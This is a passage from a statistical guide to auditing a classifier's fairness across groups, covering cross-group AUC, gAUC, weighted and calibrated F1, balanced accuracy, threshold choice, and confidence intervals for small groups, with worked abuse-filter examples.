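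These metrics have blind spots too. Borkan and colleagues constructed sets of scores with known faults and computed the metrics for each. When a group's scores moved up slightly, but not far enough for its negatives to overlap with the rest's positives, all three AUCs missed the shift. A badly placed threshold could still produce errors for that group alone. To catch this, the paper adds the average equality gap, which compares cases of the same class:

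positive average equality gap = probability that a random positive from the group outscores a random positive from the rest − ½

The negative version does the same for negative cases. Both range from −0.5 to 0.5, and zero means that neither side tends to score higher. In the shifted example, both gaps are 0.26 for group 2. Gaps with the same sign indicate that the whole group's scores have shifted, while opposite signs indicate that its classes are too close together or unusually far apart. An auditor should state which direction counts as positive, because two of the paper's definitions have opposite signs. Even with these gaps added, the metrics miss one of the constructed cases, in which the group's scores are more spread out but have the same averages and the classes still do not overlap.

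### Why the rest's AUC is not an average

Accuracy for the rest is the average of its groups' accuracies, weighted by their numbers of cases. AUC doesn't work like this. Kallus and Zhou prove that the AUC of any pooled set of groups is a weighted sum of all the within-group and cross-group values:

overall AUC = sum over all a and b of (share of positives that come from a) × (share of negatives that come from b) × xAUC(a, b)

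When a and b are the same group, xAUC(a, b) is the AUC within that group. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022), a paper on biased labels in medical data, writes out the sum for two groups. *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics* (2025) gives a version for any number of groups and notes that a weighted average of the within-group values does not give the overall AUC, because it leaves out the cross-group pairs.

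The effect on an audit can be large. The rest for group C is groups A and B, which each have a within-group AUC of 0.90. The filter's error rates are the same for both, so their scores are probably at about the same level, and the AUC of the pooled rest is about 0.90. Suppose instead that group B's scores were one standard deviation higher or lower than group A's, with the normal distributions used earlier.

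| Pairs in group C's rest | Number | Share | AUC if B runs higher | AUC if B runs lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A abusive, A acceptable | 2,560,000 | 69.4% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| B abusive, B acceptable | 90,000 | 2.4% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| A abusive, B acceptable | 720,000 | 19.5% | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| B abusive, A acceptable | 320,000 | 8.7% | 0.98 | 0.72 |
| All pairs | 3,690,000 | 100% | 0.871 | 0.899 |

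Group C's own AUC is 0.84 in both cases. It trails the rest by 0.059 if group B's scores run lower and by 0.031 if they run higher. With a tolerance of 0.05, the filter would fail in the first case and pass in the second, although it treats group C the same way in both. The upward shift lowers the rest's AUC more because group B sends many acceptable messages and few abusive ones, so raising its scores puts more pairs of messages in the wrong order.

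Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026), in *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, give an extreme case. They construct a score that separates positives from negatives perfectly inside every group, but ranks every member of one group above every member of the next. If prevalence is the same in all groups, the pooled AUC is

½ + ½ × (sum of the squared group shares)

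With three equal groups this is 0.67, and with ten it is 0.55, barely better than guessing, even though every within-group AUC is 1.

Statisticians call a metric collapsible if its overall value is a weighted average of its values in the groups. Accuracy is collapsible, and so is the true positive rate, where the weights are the groups' shares of the positive cases, but AUC is not. Movahhedrad and colleagues cite recent work on this point, including *Collapsibility of performance metrics in clinical predictive AI* (2026), by Matos, Van Calster and colleagues.

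An auditor can leave out cross-group pairs by averaging the within-group AUCs of the groups that make up the rest. *FairReL* similarly averages over all its groups, weighting them equally so that large groups don't dominate. Movahhedrad and colleagues regard such an average as a different metric from pooled AUC, suitable when people use the scores only to rank cases within a group. When one score ranks everybody, pooled AUC better reflects how the scores are used. But the average is the fairer comparison for a group against the rest, because the group's own AUC contains no cross-group pairs either. The auditor can then use BPSN and BNSP to measure the cross-group pairs and see the direction of the errors.

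The same problem affects the choice between two classifiers. Movahhedrad and colleagues compared 35 methods for detecting a language model's wrong answers, using 11,019 answers from four tasks. In one half of the data, there were 239 pairs of methods in which one method had the higher AUC on every task. In 66 of these pairs, the other method had the higher pooled AUC under some mixture of the tasks. Adjusting each method's scores to have similar distributions across tasks removed all 66 reversals. The frequency of reversals in the language data may not be typical, because many of them also depended on how strictly the answers were marked. In a study of image classifiers, none of 15 consistent winners lost its lead under any mixture of four types of image corruption.

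### Group-level AUC and the PREVENT study

Two cross-group values per group are still too many for some purposes, such as choosing between models. *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models* (Wang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a single number per group, the group-level AUC, or gAUC. The gAUC is the share of correctly ordered pairs among all positive–negative pairs in which at least one member belongs to the group. It equals the average of the group's within-group AUC and its two cross-group values, weighted by their numbers of pairs.

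They tested it on PREVENT, the American Heart Association's equation for predicting cardiovascular disease. They drew a test set of 166,088 people from a database of US health records, of whom 2,934 had a heart attack, stroke or similar event during follow-up. They also computed a version based on the concordance index, which is the probability that, of two people, the one who has an event sooner has the higher predicted risk.

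| Group | Within-group AUC | gAUC | Within-group concordance | Group-level concordance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic or Latino | 0.781 | 0.710 | 0.779 | 0.841 |
| Not Hispanic or Latino | 0.777 | 0.785 | 0.789 | 0.775 |
| Asian | 0.785 | 0.710 | 0.769 | 0.840 |
| Black | 0.772 | 0.790 | 0.777 | 0.765 |
| White | 0.773 | 0.789 | 0.776 | 0.767 |
| Public insurance | 0.676 | 0.825 | 0.683 | 0.630 |

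The within-group AUCs differ by only 0.004 across ethnic groups, while the gAUCs differ by 0.075. Wang, Hong and colleagues take this as evidence that auditing within-group values alone can miss meaningful differences. The shifted example shows that this is right in principle.

Group-level concordance, however, contradicts gAUC. Hispanic and Asian patients have the lowest gAUC in their respective categories but the highest group-level concordance, and patients with public insurance do well on one measure and badly on the other. The two measures should be close, because fewer than 2% of the people had an event, so nearly all the pairs in either measure match someone who had an event with someone who did not. The within-group columns do agree, to within 0.016. Differences in length of follow-up between groups might explain some of the reversal, but it is large enough that an auditor should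 recompute both gAUC and group-level concordance before relying on either.

Even when the calculation is correct, gAUC can't reveal which of two groups is at a disadvantage. With only two groups, every cross-group pair involves both of them, so the same pairs enter both gAUCs. In the shifted example, with groups of equal size and equal prevalence, each gAUC is

(0.900 + 0.977 + 0.717) / 3 = 0.865

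Both groups get the same value, although their false positive rates are 18% and 54%. If the within-group AUCs had differed, the gap in gAUC would have been exactly a third of the gap in AUC, because the groups share the other two thirds of their pairs. For two such groups, gAUC is therefore less sensitive than the within-group AUC it is meant to improve on.

Group size also affects the gAUC. Suppose group 2 has a tenth of the cases and group 1 has the rest, with prevalence still equal. About 95% of the small group's pairs are now cross-group, compared with 18% of the large group's, and the gAUC is 0.850 for the small group and 0.890 for the large one. These values would be the same if the small group's scores were one standard deviation too low instead of too high, so the auditor can't tell from them whether to expect false positives or missed cases. Hispanic patients were 11% of the PREVENT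 test set and non-Hispanic patients 79%, so part of the gap of 0.075 may reflect group size.

Differences in prevalence can also hide the shift. If the two groups were the same size but 30% of group 2's cases were positive and only 10% of group 1's, the gAUCs would be 0.914 and 0.918, both above the within-group value of 0.90. This is because the pairs with a positive from group 2 and a negative from group 1, which the classifier orders well, would outnumber those it orders badly. The false positive rates would still be 18% and 54%.

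Wang, Hong and colleagues acknowledge some of these limits. They count gAUC's symmetric treatment of the two directions as a gain in simplicity, leave its behaviour with unbalanced data for later work, and say it shouldn't replace more detailed analysis of errors by group. *Towards Fair Predictions* (2026) keeps the directions separate in its analysis of PREVENT by sex. It finds that the equation ranks women among women slightly better than men among men, and that the two cross-group values differ by less than these within-group values do. This result is more informative because it rules out a large shift between the sexes in either direction.

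For most audits, the within-group, BPSN and BNSP values together are a better summary than gAUC. For 15 groups, they come to 45 numbers, compared with 225 for the full table of within-group and cross-group values. A low BPSN or BNSP value can also show whether the model scores a group too high or too low relative to the rest.

### AUC with several classes

A filter that sorts messages into abusive, spam and acceptable gives each message three scores, one per class. Within a group, the auditor computes a class-versus-rest AUC for each class. For "spam", she ranks the group's messages by their spam score and applies the same formula as before. This gives her three AUCs per group, but she usually wants a single AUC for each group.

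The macro average is the unweighted mean of the class AUCs. The support-weighted average weights each class AUC by the class's share of the group's cases, as weighted F1 does with F1 scores. *Verifier Warnings Do Not Improve Comprehensibility Prediction* (2026), a study of models that predict how easy program code is to understand, reports both weighted AUC and weighted F1.

Weighting class AUCs by support is risky when comparing groups. Suppose the AUCs are 0.85 for abusive, 0.95 for spam and 0.90 for acceptable messages in both groups. The first group's messages are 20% abusive, 10% spam and 70% acceptable, and the second group's are 10%, 40% and 50%. The macro average is 0.90 for both, but the weighted average is 0.895 for the first and 0.915 for the second. This difference comes entirely from the mix of messages. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) proves that changing the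 number of positive cases in a class leaves the class AUCs and their macro average unchanged but can change the average weighted by positives. The macro and weighted averages are equal only when class size and class AUC are uncorrelated.

The macro average can also mislead when each case belongs to exactly one class, because the mix of classes in the "rest" can differ between groups. Suppose that in every group, abusive messages outscore 95% of acceptable ones but only 70% of spam, which resembles abuse more closely. In a group where a tenth of the non-abusive messages are spam, the AUC for "abusive" is 0.1 × 0.70 + 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.925. In a group where half are spam, it is 0.825. The AUCs differ by 0.10 even though the filter separates abusive messages from each other kind equally well in both groups. To rule this out, the auditor can compute separate AUCs for abusive messages against spam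 and against acceptable messages, and compare those between groups.

A small group may have no cases in some class, which leaves no pairs to count and makes the AUC for that class undefined. It should not go into the results as 0, which would mean the classifier ordered every pair wrongly, or as 0.5, which would mean it ordered them no better than chance. *FOCUS* (2026), a benchmark for models that read retinal images, reports an AUC gap between two groups only when both AUCs are defined.

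Software that skips a missing class can produce a false gap in the macro average. If group C had no spam, its average over the other two classes would be (0.85 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.875, against 0.90 for a group with the same class AUCs and some spam. The auditor should either average over the classes that all groups have, or list each class's AUC and leave the missing one blank. In a two-class audit, a group with no abusive messages has no within-group AUC and no BNSP AUC, but the auditor can still compute its BPSN AUC by ranking the group's acceptable messages against abusive messages from everyone else. This value is enough to show whether the filter scores the group's messages too high.

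## Computing weighted F1 for each group

F1 depends on the labels the filter assigns at the shared threshold, so it can reveal faults that within-group AUC misses. The two shifted groups from the AUC calculations have the same AUC, but if 20% of the cases in each are positive, their weighted F1 scores are 0.83 and 0.60. But F1 also changes with prevalence, which depends on what a group's members write and may have nothing to do with how well the filter works.

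### From four counts to one score

Weighted F1 needs an F1 score for each class. For group A the steps are:

1. Treat "abusive" as the positive class. With 640 true positives, 320 false positives and 160 false negatives, F1 is 1,280 / 1,760 = 0.727.
2. Treat "acceptable" as the positive class. The 2,880 true negatives now count as true positives, and the two kinds of error swap places. F1 is 5,760 / 6,240 = 0.923.
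3. Multiply each score by its class's share of the group's messages and add the results: 0.2 × 0.727 + 0.8 × 0.923 = 0.884.

To compute weighted F1 for the rest, the auditor adds the other groups' confusion matrices cell by cell and repeats the steps. Averaging the other groups' weighted F1 scores gives a slightly different result, because F1 is not collapsible either. The difference is tiny here, with scores of 0.8984 and 0.8981 for the groups other than A.

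| Group | F1, abusive class | F1, acceptable class | Weighted F1 | Weighted F1 of the rest | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.727 | 0.923 | 0.884 | 0.898 | −0.014 |
| B | 0.593 | 0.936 | 0.902 | 0.883 | +0.019 |
| C | 0.667 | 0.911 | 0.862 | 0.887 | −0.025 |

Groups A and B should score the same, because the filter finds 80% of the abusive messages in each and wrongly flags 10% of the acceptable ones. Yet group B's F1 on the abusive class is 0.135 lower than group A's, while its weighted F1 is 0.018 higher. Of the three groups, B ranks last on abusive-class F1 and first on weighted F1.

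### How prevalence enters the formula

Write π for a group's prevalence, t for its true positive rate and f for its false positive rate. Out of n messages, πtn are true positives, π(1 − t)n are false negatives and (1 − π)fn are false positives. Putting these into F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) makes n cancel:

F1 = 2πt / (π(1 + t) + (1 − π)f)

Group A gets 0.32 / 0.44 = 0.727 and group B gets 0.16 / 0.27 = 0.593. Dividing top and bottom by π shows where the difference comes from:

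F1 = 2t / (1 + t + f(1 − π)/π)

Prevalence appears only in the last term, multiplied by the false positive rate, so a filter with no false positives would have the same F1 at any prevalence. With any other filter, F1 falls as abuse becomes rarer, because there are more acceptable messages to flag by mistake for each abusive one.

The table keeps the filter's two rates at 0.80 and 0.10 and changes only the share of abusive messages.

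| Prevalence | Precision | F1, abusive class | Macro F1 | Weighted F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.889 | 0.842 | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0.850 |
| 20% | 0.667 | 0.727 | 0.825 | 0.884 | 0.880 |
| 10% | 0.471 | 0.593 | 0.765 | 0.902 | 0.890 |
| 5% | 0.296 | 0.432 | 0.687 | 0.917 | 0.895 |
| 1% | 0.075 | 0.137 | 0.542 | 0.938 | 0.899 |

Weighted F1 rises because the acceptable class, which is easy to classify correctly, gets most of the weight. At a prevalence of 1%, more than nine in ten of the filter's flags are wrong, yet weighted F1 is 0.938. A filter that never flagged anything would score higher, at 0.985. Even on group B, such a filter would score 0.853, nearly as much as the real filter scores on group C.

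This can cause false alarms in an audit. Two groups with prevalences of 50% and 1% would differ by 0.089 in weighted F1, more than a tolerance of 0.05, even if the filter made errors at the same rates in both. Low prevalence can also hide a real fault. The filter's true positive rate for group B could fall from 0.80 to 0.63 before the group's weighted F1 fell to group A's 0.884. The filter would then miss 37 of group B's 100 abusive messages instead of 20.

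Li (2024), in *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation*, scored five kinds of trained model with 18 metrics across 156 simulated scenarios. The scenarios differed in prevalence but not in sample size or in the relationships between variables. Metrics that depend less on prevalence scored and ranked the models more consistently, and AUC was the most consistent.

### Equal error rates mean unequal precision

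Precision, the share of flags that are right, obeys a simple rule in terms of odds:

precision / (1 − precision) = π / (1 − π) × t / f

For group A the right-hand side is 0.25 × 8 = 2, which gives a precision of 0.667. For group B it is 0.111 × 8 = 0.889, which gives a precision of 0.471. Groups with the same t and f but different prevalence must therefore differ in precision, unless the classifier makes no false positives. Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) proves the equivalent result that if groups differ in prevalence but have equal precision at some threshold, their false positive rates or false negative rates must differ at that threshold. To give group B's flags the same precision as group A's without missing more abuse, the filter would have to flag only 4.4% of group B's acceptable messages instead of 10%.

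Her case was COMPAS, whose unequal error rates ProPublica had reported. At cut-offs of 4 and above, its precision was about the same for Black and white defendants. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reproduces the pattern with simulated scores for two groups, with prevalences of 50% and 30%. A given score corresponds to the same probability in both groups, but at every shared threshold, the group with the higher prevalence had more false positives and fewer false negatives.

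The simulation also shows that the identical error rates of groups A and B are a special case. If the filter's scores were accurate probabilities for both groups, it would tend to flag more of group A's acceptable messages and miss less of its abuse. When prevalence differs between groups, an auditor can't tell from unequal F1 alone whether the filter separates the classes less well in one of them. The developers also can't equalise precision and both error rates across such groups unless the filter is perfect.

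### Weighted, macro or single-class

An audit report that gives only "F1" could mean any of several numbers. The Python library scikit-learn computes them all with one function, and the user picks the type of average (*sklearn.metrics.f1 score*). For group B, F1 is 0.593 for the abusive class only, 0.765 for the macro average (which counts both classes equally), 0.902 for the weighted average and 0.890 for the micro average. The micro average pools the counts of all classes before computing F1, and it equals accuracy when every case has exactly one class.

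Macro F1 can mean either the average of the class F1 scores or the harmonic mean of precision and recall, each averaged over the classes (Opitz, 2024, *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*). For group B, the second definition gives 0.782. The two can differ by as much as 0.5, and Opitz reports that one team in a research competition trained its model for the wrong one.

Opitz judged the common metrics against five properties. A metric should not fall when the classifier gets another case right, or rise when it gets another one wrong. It should respond to which class the errors are in, be a plain average over classes, stay the same when prevalence changes, and have a known maximum score for random guessing. Weighted F1 has only the second property, sensitivity to class. An example shows how it fails the first. Suppose a test set has 50 abusive and 50 acceptable messages and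 a filter labels all of them acceptable. Its weighted F1 is 0.3333. If we add an acceptable message that the filter wrongly flags, the score rises to 0.3344, because the new message adds weight to the class with the higher F1. This happens only when the filter is very poor, and for groups A, B and C any further error lowers the score.

A bigger problem for an audit is that weighted F1 adds little to accuracy. Opitz found that weighted F1 behaves much like accuracy, is harder to interpret, and has no clear advantage over it. For the abuse filter, the two metrics rank the three groups in the same order and differ by at most 0.012 for any group.

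With more classes, weighting can hide a small class's poor score. In an example by Baygin and colleagues, a classifier sorts 1,000 cases into classes of 800, 150 and 50, with F1 scores of 0.944, 0.733 and 0.444. Weighted F1 is 0.888 and macro F1 is 0.707. If the smallest class's F1 dropped to zero and the others stayed the same, weighted F1 would fall by only 0.022, but macro F1 would fall by 0.148. Macro F1 is the better choice when rare classes matter. However, it also changes with prevalence, and it ranks group B last in the running example. Single-class F1 suits a filter where only one class is of interest. If an audit plan requires weighted F1, the F1 score for each class should appear next to it.

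### What the average hides about the errors

F1 adds false positives and false negatives together, and weighted F1 averages over the classes, so groups with very different errors can get the same score. For example, a group D could have the same size and prevalence as group A, but the filter finds 64% of its abusive messages instead of 80%, and wrongly flags 5% of its acceptable ones instead of 10%. Group D's weighted F1 is 0.884, the same as group A's. Yet people in group D who receive abuse are much worse off than those in group A, and people who write acceptable messages are better off.

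Grazioso and colleagues measured how much an average can hide when there are more than two classes. For each true class, they compared how often the classifier assigned men and women to each possible class, and took the largest difference. On their census data, the gap in overall accuracy was 0.037, but the largest difference was 0.334, apparently in how often the classifier recognised people with low incomes and high education. In records of students who dropped out, stayed enrolled or graduated, grouped by gender and by whether they were international students, the accuracy gap was 0.243 and the largest difference was 0.614. The largest of many differences will always look worse than an average, and some of the student groups may be small, so part of the 0.614 could be chance. The paper did not compute weighted F1, but weighted F1 stays so close to accuracy that it would probably have hidden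 much the same differences.

The direction of an error matters as well as its frequency. The paper gives the example of a hospital system that sorts patients into routine, urgent and emergency, and recognises 90% of emergencies in one group but 60% in another. Recall shows that the system misses 40% of the second group's emergencies, but not whether it labels them urgent or routine, which would put them last in the queue. To find out, the auditor has to divide each off-diagonal cell of the confusion matrix by the number of cases in its true class and compare the results.

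### Recomputing F1 at a common prevalence

If prevalence is what makes F1 hard to compare, one remedy is to give every group the same prevalence on paper. Siblini, Fréry and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, call the result a calibrated metric. The word has nothing to do here with scores that match observed frequencies. They choose a reference prevalence π₀ and multiply the false positives by a factor:

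k = π(1 − π₀) / (π₀(1 − π))

calibrated F1 = 2TP / (2TP + k × FP + FN)

The factor changes a group's ratio of negative to positive cases to what it would be if the group's prevalence were π₀. The suggested reference for π₀ is the average prevalence over all the groups. For the filter, the auditors might use 18%, the share of abusive messages in the whole test set. Group B's factor is then 0.506, so its 90 false positives count as 45.6, and its F1 on the abusive class rises from 0.593 to 0.709.

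Putting π₀ into the earlier formula with the group's own t and f gives the same answer without reweighting the counts. For calibrated weighted F1, the auditor does this for both classes and weights the results by 18% and 82%.

| Group | Weighted F1 | Gap to the rest | Weighted F1 at 18% | Gap to the rest at 18% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.884 | −0.014 | 0.887 | +0.003 |
| B | 0.902 | +0.019 | 0.887 | 0.000 |
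| C | 0.862 | −0.025 | 0.868 | −0.019 |

Groups A and B now have the same score, as they should. Group C still trails because the filter finds a smaller share of its abuse, but about a fifth of its original gap came from differences in prevalence.

Siblini and colleagues tested the method on a million simulated cases, lowering the share of positives from 50% to 0.1%. Ordinary F1 changed a great deal, while calibrated F1 hardly changed. They then made the classes harder to separate while varying prevalence at random. Calibrated F1 fell smoothly as the task got harder, while ordinary F1 fluctuated. So the correction removes the effect of prevalence, but the score still falls when the classifier gets worse. The correction assumes that a group's error rates would stay the same if its prevalence changed, which may be false if people who rarely send abuse also send a subtler kind.

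The size of the gap also depends on the reference prevalence. Group C's calibrated weighted F1 would trail that of groups A and B by 0.005 at a reference of 5%, 0.019 at 18% and 0.052 at 50%. Auditors with a tolerance of 0.05 could therefore pass or fail the filter by choosing the reference. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) reports the same sensitivity when using calibrated F1 to match labels to features inside a language model, and uses a reference of 0.1%, chosen after several rounds of manual tuning. Such tuning is fine for developing a method, but auditors need to fix the reference before they see any results. F1 on the abusive class is less sensitive to the reference, with gaps of 0.043, 0.060 and 0.064 at the same three prevalences.

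At a reference of 50%, calibrated weighted F1 equals calibrated macro F1 because both classes have equal weight. Opitz shows that this holds for any number of classes of equal size.

### Balanced accuracy and the two error rates

Balanced accuracy is a simpler way to remove the effect of prevalence, because prevalence doesn't enter its formula. It is the average of the true positive rate and one minus the false positive rate, which equals the AUC when an auditor has labels but no scores. With several classes, it is the average recall. Groups A and B both score 0.85, and group C scores 0.80. Balanced accuracy is the only standard metric in Opitz's comparison with all five properties, and a filter that never flags anything scores 0.5 at any prevalence.

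Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Balanced Accuracy* for using balanced accuracy to evaluate language models. Researchers often use one model as a judge to label another's answers, for instance as violating a safety policy or not, and compare models by the share of violations. If the true share is x, the measured share is tx + f(1 − x), where t and f are the judge's true and false positive rates. The measured difference between two models is therefore the true difference multiplied by t − f, so the best judge for comparing models has the largest t − f. Balanced accuracy is (t − f + 1) / 2, so it ranks judges in the same order.

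In one of their real cases, with 83 violations among 1,000 answers, judge A found 76% of the violations and cleared 85% of the harmless answers. Judge B found 57% and cleared 92%. Judge B scored higher on accuracy, F1 and macro F1, but judge A scored higher on balanced accuracy, 0.81 to 0.75. This case alone doesn't prove much, because it assumes that t − f is the right measure. Their simulation is better evidence. In each of 100,000 random scenarios, they checked which of three judges most often ranked five models correctly. Choosing the judge with the highest balanced accuracy identified that judge 75% of the time, compared with 71% for macro F1, 68% for accuracy and 62% for F1.

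The argument applies only partly to group audits. Its purpose was to compare models using one judge with the same error rates throughout, whereas an audit checks whether the error rates are the same across groups. Balanced accuracy is still independent of prevalence in an audit. But it is an average, so a group with t = 0.90 and f = 0.20 scores 0.85, the same as groups A and B. It also depends heavily on the rarer class. If the filter caught one more of group C's 20 abusive messages, the group's balanced accuracy would rise by 0.025 and its weighted F1 by only 0.011.

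For these reasons, auditors should report the two error rates alongside whichever summary they choose. Collot and colleagues object to reporting a pair of rates because somebody has to choose a judge, and one judge may do better on one rate while another does better on the other. An auditor doesn't have to choose a winner, so she should report when a filter misses more abuse in one group and wrongly flags more messages in another.

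### When plain F1 is the right measure

Correcting for prevalence also hides a real difference between the groups. Of the 170 messages that the filter flags in group B, 90 (53%) are acceptable, compared with 33% in group A. Moderators still have to review these false alarms, and recalculating at 18% prevalence doesn't reduce their workload. Siblini and colleagues make the same point about fraud detection, where false alerts annoy customers and waste staff time. They say that dependence on prevalence is not a flaw in itself, and they propose calibrated metrics as an addition to the ordinary ones.

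Whether to put equal error rates or equal precision first depends on whose position the audit examines. Grazioso and colleagues associate equal error rates with the person being judged and equal precision with the decision maker. Someone in group B who writes an acceptable message runs the same 10% risk of a wrong flag as someone in group A, but a moderator who sees only the flags can trust group B's less. If the audit is about moderators' workload or how far to rely on a flag, the natural measure is F1 on the abusive class at actual prevalence, or just precision. Weighted F1 is a poor choice here because it is highest for the group with the least reliable flags.

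Plain F1 needs test data with the real prevalence. *Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing* (2025) tests a diabetes model on equal numbers of patients with and without the disease, though about 11.6% of Americans have it. The paper warns that its precision figures may be optimistic, and relies mainly on AUC and recall. With the abuse filter's error rates, F1 falls from 0.842 on a balanced test set to 0.62 at a prevalence of 11.6%. When the real prevalence in each group is known from elsewhere, the auditor can use it as π₀ in the formula to estimate the workload.

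### The threshold behind the labels

An F1 score depends on the classifier's threshold, so an audit should record how the operator chose it. Suppose the platform set the filter's threshold once, on an earlier sample of messages from all users, at the point where the filter caught about 80% of the abuse. Other rules would have given other thresholds. Baygin and colleagues also calculated what the errors at each of their five thresholds would cost if a missed positive were 20 times as expensive as a false alarm. The threshold chosen to maximise F1 on a separate sample also gave the highest F1 on the test data, 0.738, but its errors cost the most of the five. They cost 474 units per 1,000 cases, compared with 274 for the threshold chosen to catch at least 95% of positives.

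Choosing the threshold on the test data makes the results look too good, and Collot and colleagues advise keeping a separate labelled set for it. The problem is worst for small groups. If group C has 20 abusive messages, an auditor could pick the threshold that happens to suit those 20 and report an F1 that later samples would not match.

Even with plenty of data, tuning a separate threshold for each group can hide a gap in how the filter treats people now. An audit at the shared threshold measures that treatment. With separate thresholds, the audit measures how well the filter could treat each group if the operator adjusted it, which is closer to what AUC measures. In the example of the two shifted groups, the same tuning rule would put the second group's threshold one standard deviation higher and give both groups a weighted F1 of 0.83. The report would show no gap, even though the filter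 in use would still flag 54% of the second group's acceptable messages. Separate thresholds are one possible fix, but an auditor should first measure the filter at the shared threshold.

Tuning each group's threshold for F1 can create unequal treatment where there was none. Suppose two groups' scores follow the same normal distributions as the first shifted group's, but 20% of cases are positive in one group and 10% in the other. The threshold with the highest F1 on the positive class is about 1.3 for the group with 20% positives and 1.6 for the other. At those thresholds, the classifier finds 70% and 58% of the positives, respectively. Any shared threshold would find the same proportion in both groups.

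## Measuring uncertainty when groups are small

The filter's AUC is 0.06 lower for group C than for everyone else, and its weighted F1 is 0.025 lower. Both gaps depend on only 20 abusive messages, and a different 20 might have produced different gaps. Before interpreting a gap, auditors need to know how much each group's figure would vary from sample to sample.

The usual measure of uncertainty is the standard error, the typical distance between an estimate and the value that an unlimited supply of similar cases would give. The estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors is an approximate 95% confidence interval. If auditors repeated the exercise many times with new samples, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value.

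### The rarer class limits precision

Hanley and McNeil's 1982 formula gives the standard error of an AUC from the AUC itself (θ), the number of positive cases (P) and the number of negative cases (N).

variance = [θ(1 − θ) + (P − 1)(Q₁ − θ²) + (N − 1)(Q₂ − θ²)] / (P × N)

Q₁ = θ / (2 − θ)  Q₂ = 2θ² / (1 + θ)

The standard error is the square root of the variance. Q₁ is the probability that two random positives both outrank the same negative, and Q₂ is the probability that one positive outranks two random negatives. The formula includes them because the positive-negative pairs are not independent. Each abusive message in group C belongs to 80 pairs.

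| Group | Abusive | Acceptable | Standard error at AUC 0.90 | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 3,200 | 0.007 | ±0.015 |
| B | 100 | 900 | 0.021 | ±0.041 |
| C | 20 | 80 | 0.048 | ±0.093 |

The standard error here depends far more on the number of abusive messages than on the total. If the auditors labelled another 7,920 acceptable messages from group C, it would fall only from 0.048 to 0.046. Labelling another 20 abusive messages instead would lower it to 0.034. Adding acceptable messages can't lower the variance below (Q₂ − θ²) / P, the limit it approaches as N grows.

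At group C's observed AUC of 0.84, the standard error is larger, at 0.058. The standard error for the rest is 0.007. The standard error of the gap is the square root of the sum of the two variances, which is again 0.058. The 95% interval for the gap of −0.06 therefore runs from about −0.17 to +0.05. The data are compatible with the filter working slightly better for group C than for everyone else, or far worse.

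A small group reduces the precision of some cross-group AUCs more than others. Group C's BPSN AUC compares its 80 acceptable messages with 900 abusive messages from everyone else, and at an AUC of 0.90 the same formula gives a standard error of 0.012. Its BNSP AUC still depends on the group's 20 abusive messages, so its standard error is 0.046. The auditors can therefore say fairly precisely whether the filter scores group C's acceptable messages too high, but not whether it scores the group's abusive messages too low.

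### Intervals for AUC

The Hanley–McNeil formula assumes that the scores follow exponential distributions. With the normal distributions used earlier, group C's standard error at an AUC of 0.90 would be 0.038 instead of 0.048. The formula is useful for planning an audit before any scores exist. Cho, Matthews and Harel compare it with several alternatives in *Confidence intervals for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve* (2018). They divide by (P − 1)(N − 1) instead of P × N to remove a slight underestimate, which would raise group C's standard error from 0.048 to 0.049.

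Once the auditors have scores, DeLong's method is the usual choice because it assumes nothing about the score distribution. For each abusive message, it calculates the share of acceptable messages that score lower, and for each acceptable message, the share of abusive messages that score higher. The variance of the AUC is the variance of the first set of shares divided by P, plus the variance of the second set divided by N.

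DeLong's method fails when a group's classes separate perfectly. Suppose a group has 5 abusive and 15 acceptable messages, and every abusive one scores higher than every acceptable one. All the shares are then 1, their variance is zero, and the interval runs from 1 to 1, even though 20 messages are too few to determine the AUC exactly.

*meval* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025) describes a toolbox for comparing a model's performance across groups. The toolbox uses DeLong's method by default, but switches to Newcombe's for groups of 50 or fewer cases and for any group with an AUC of 1. Newcombe's variance formula resembles Hanley and McNeil's, with the average class size in place of P and N in the numerator. Putting an AUC of 1 into this formula would also give a variance of zero, so Newcombe's method calculates the standard error at each candidate value for the true AUC and keeps the candidates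 within 1.96 standard errors of the observed AUC. For the group of 20 messages, this gives an interval from about 0.7 to 1.

Symmetric intervals can also extend above 1. An auditor can avoid this by computing the interval for the logit, ln(AUC / (1 − AUC)), and converting its ends back to AUC. Group C's interval then runs from 0.69 to 0.92 instead of 0.73 to 0.95. In simulations for *Revisiting sample size planning for receiver operating characteristic studies* (2022), close to 95% of the intervals computed from DeLong's variance with this transformation contained the true value (their coverage), with as few as 63 cases in total. However, one of the paper's main examples has equal numbers of positives and negatives, so coverage may be worse for a group of 63 with only five positives.

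Another approach is the bootstrap. The auditor draws a new sample of the same size from the group's own cases, with replacement, and recomputes the AUC. After a thousand or more repetitions, the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles form the interval. A resample with no positive cases has no AUC. With 3 positives among 30 cases, this happens about 4% of the time. Bissoto and colleagues skipped such resamples in their X-ray study. For small samples, Sutariya and Petersen's toolbox uses a stratified bootstrap, which draws the positives and negatives separately so that every resample has the original number of each. Stratifying is better for a very small group, because skipping leaves out the resamples that show how little the data can establish.

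If the group itself has cases of only one class, its within-group AUC is undefined, so there is no interval to compute.

### Intervals for error rates and F1

The true and false positive rates are proportions, but the textbook interval for a proportion, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is unreliable in small samples. Group C's true positive rate is 14 out of 20, for which the textbook interval is 0.50 to 0.90. The Wilson interval, which in effect adds about four imaginary cases, half of them successes, is 0.48 to 0.85.

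*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) used simulations to compare the textbook interval with the Wilson interval and two similar methods. With high success rates and fewer than 50 cases, the textbook interval's coverage often fell below 90% and sometimes to 60% or less. Coverage for the other three methods stayed close to 95%.

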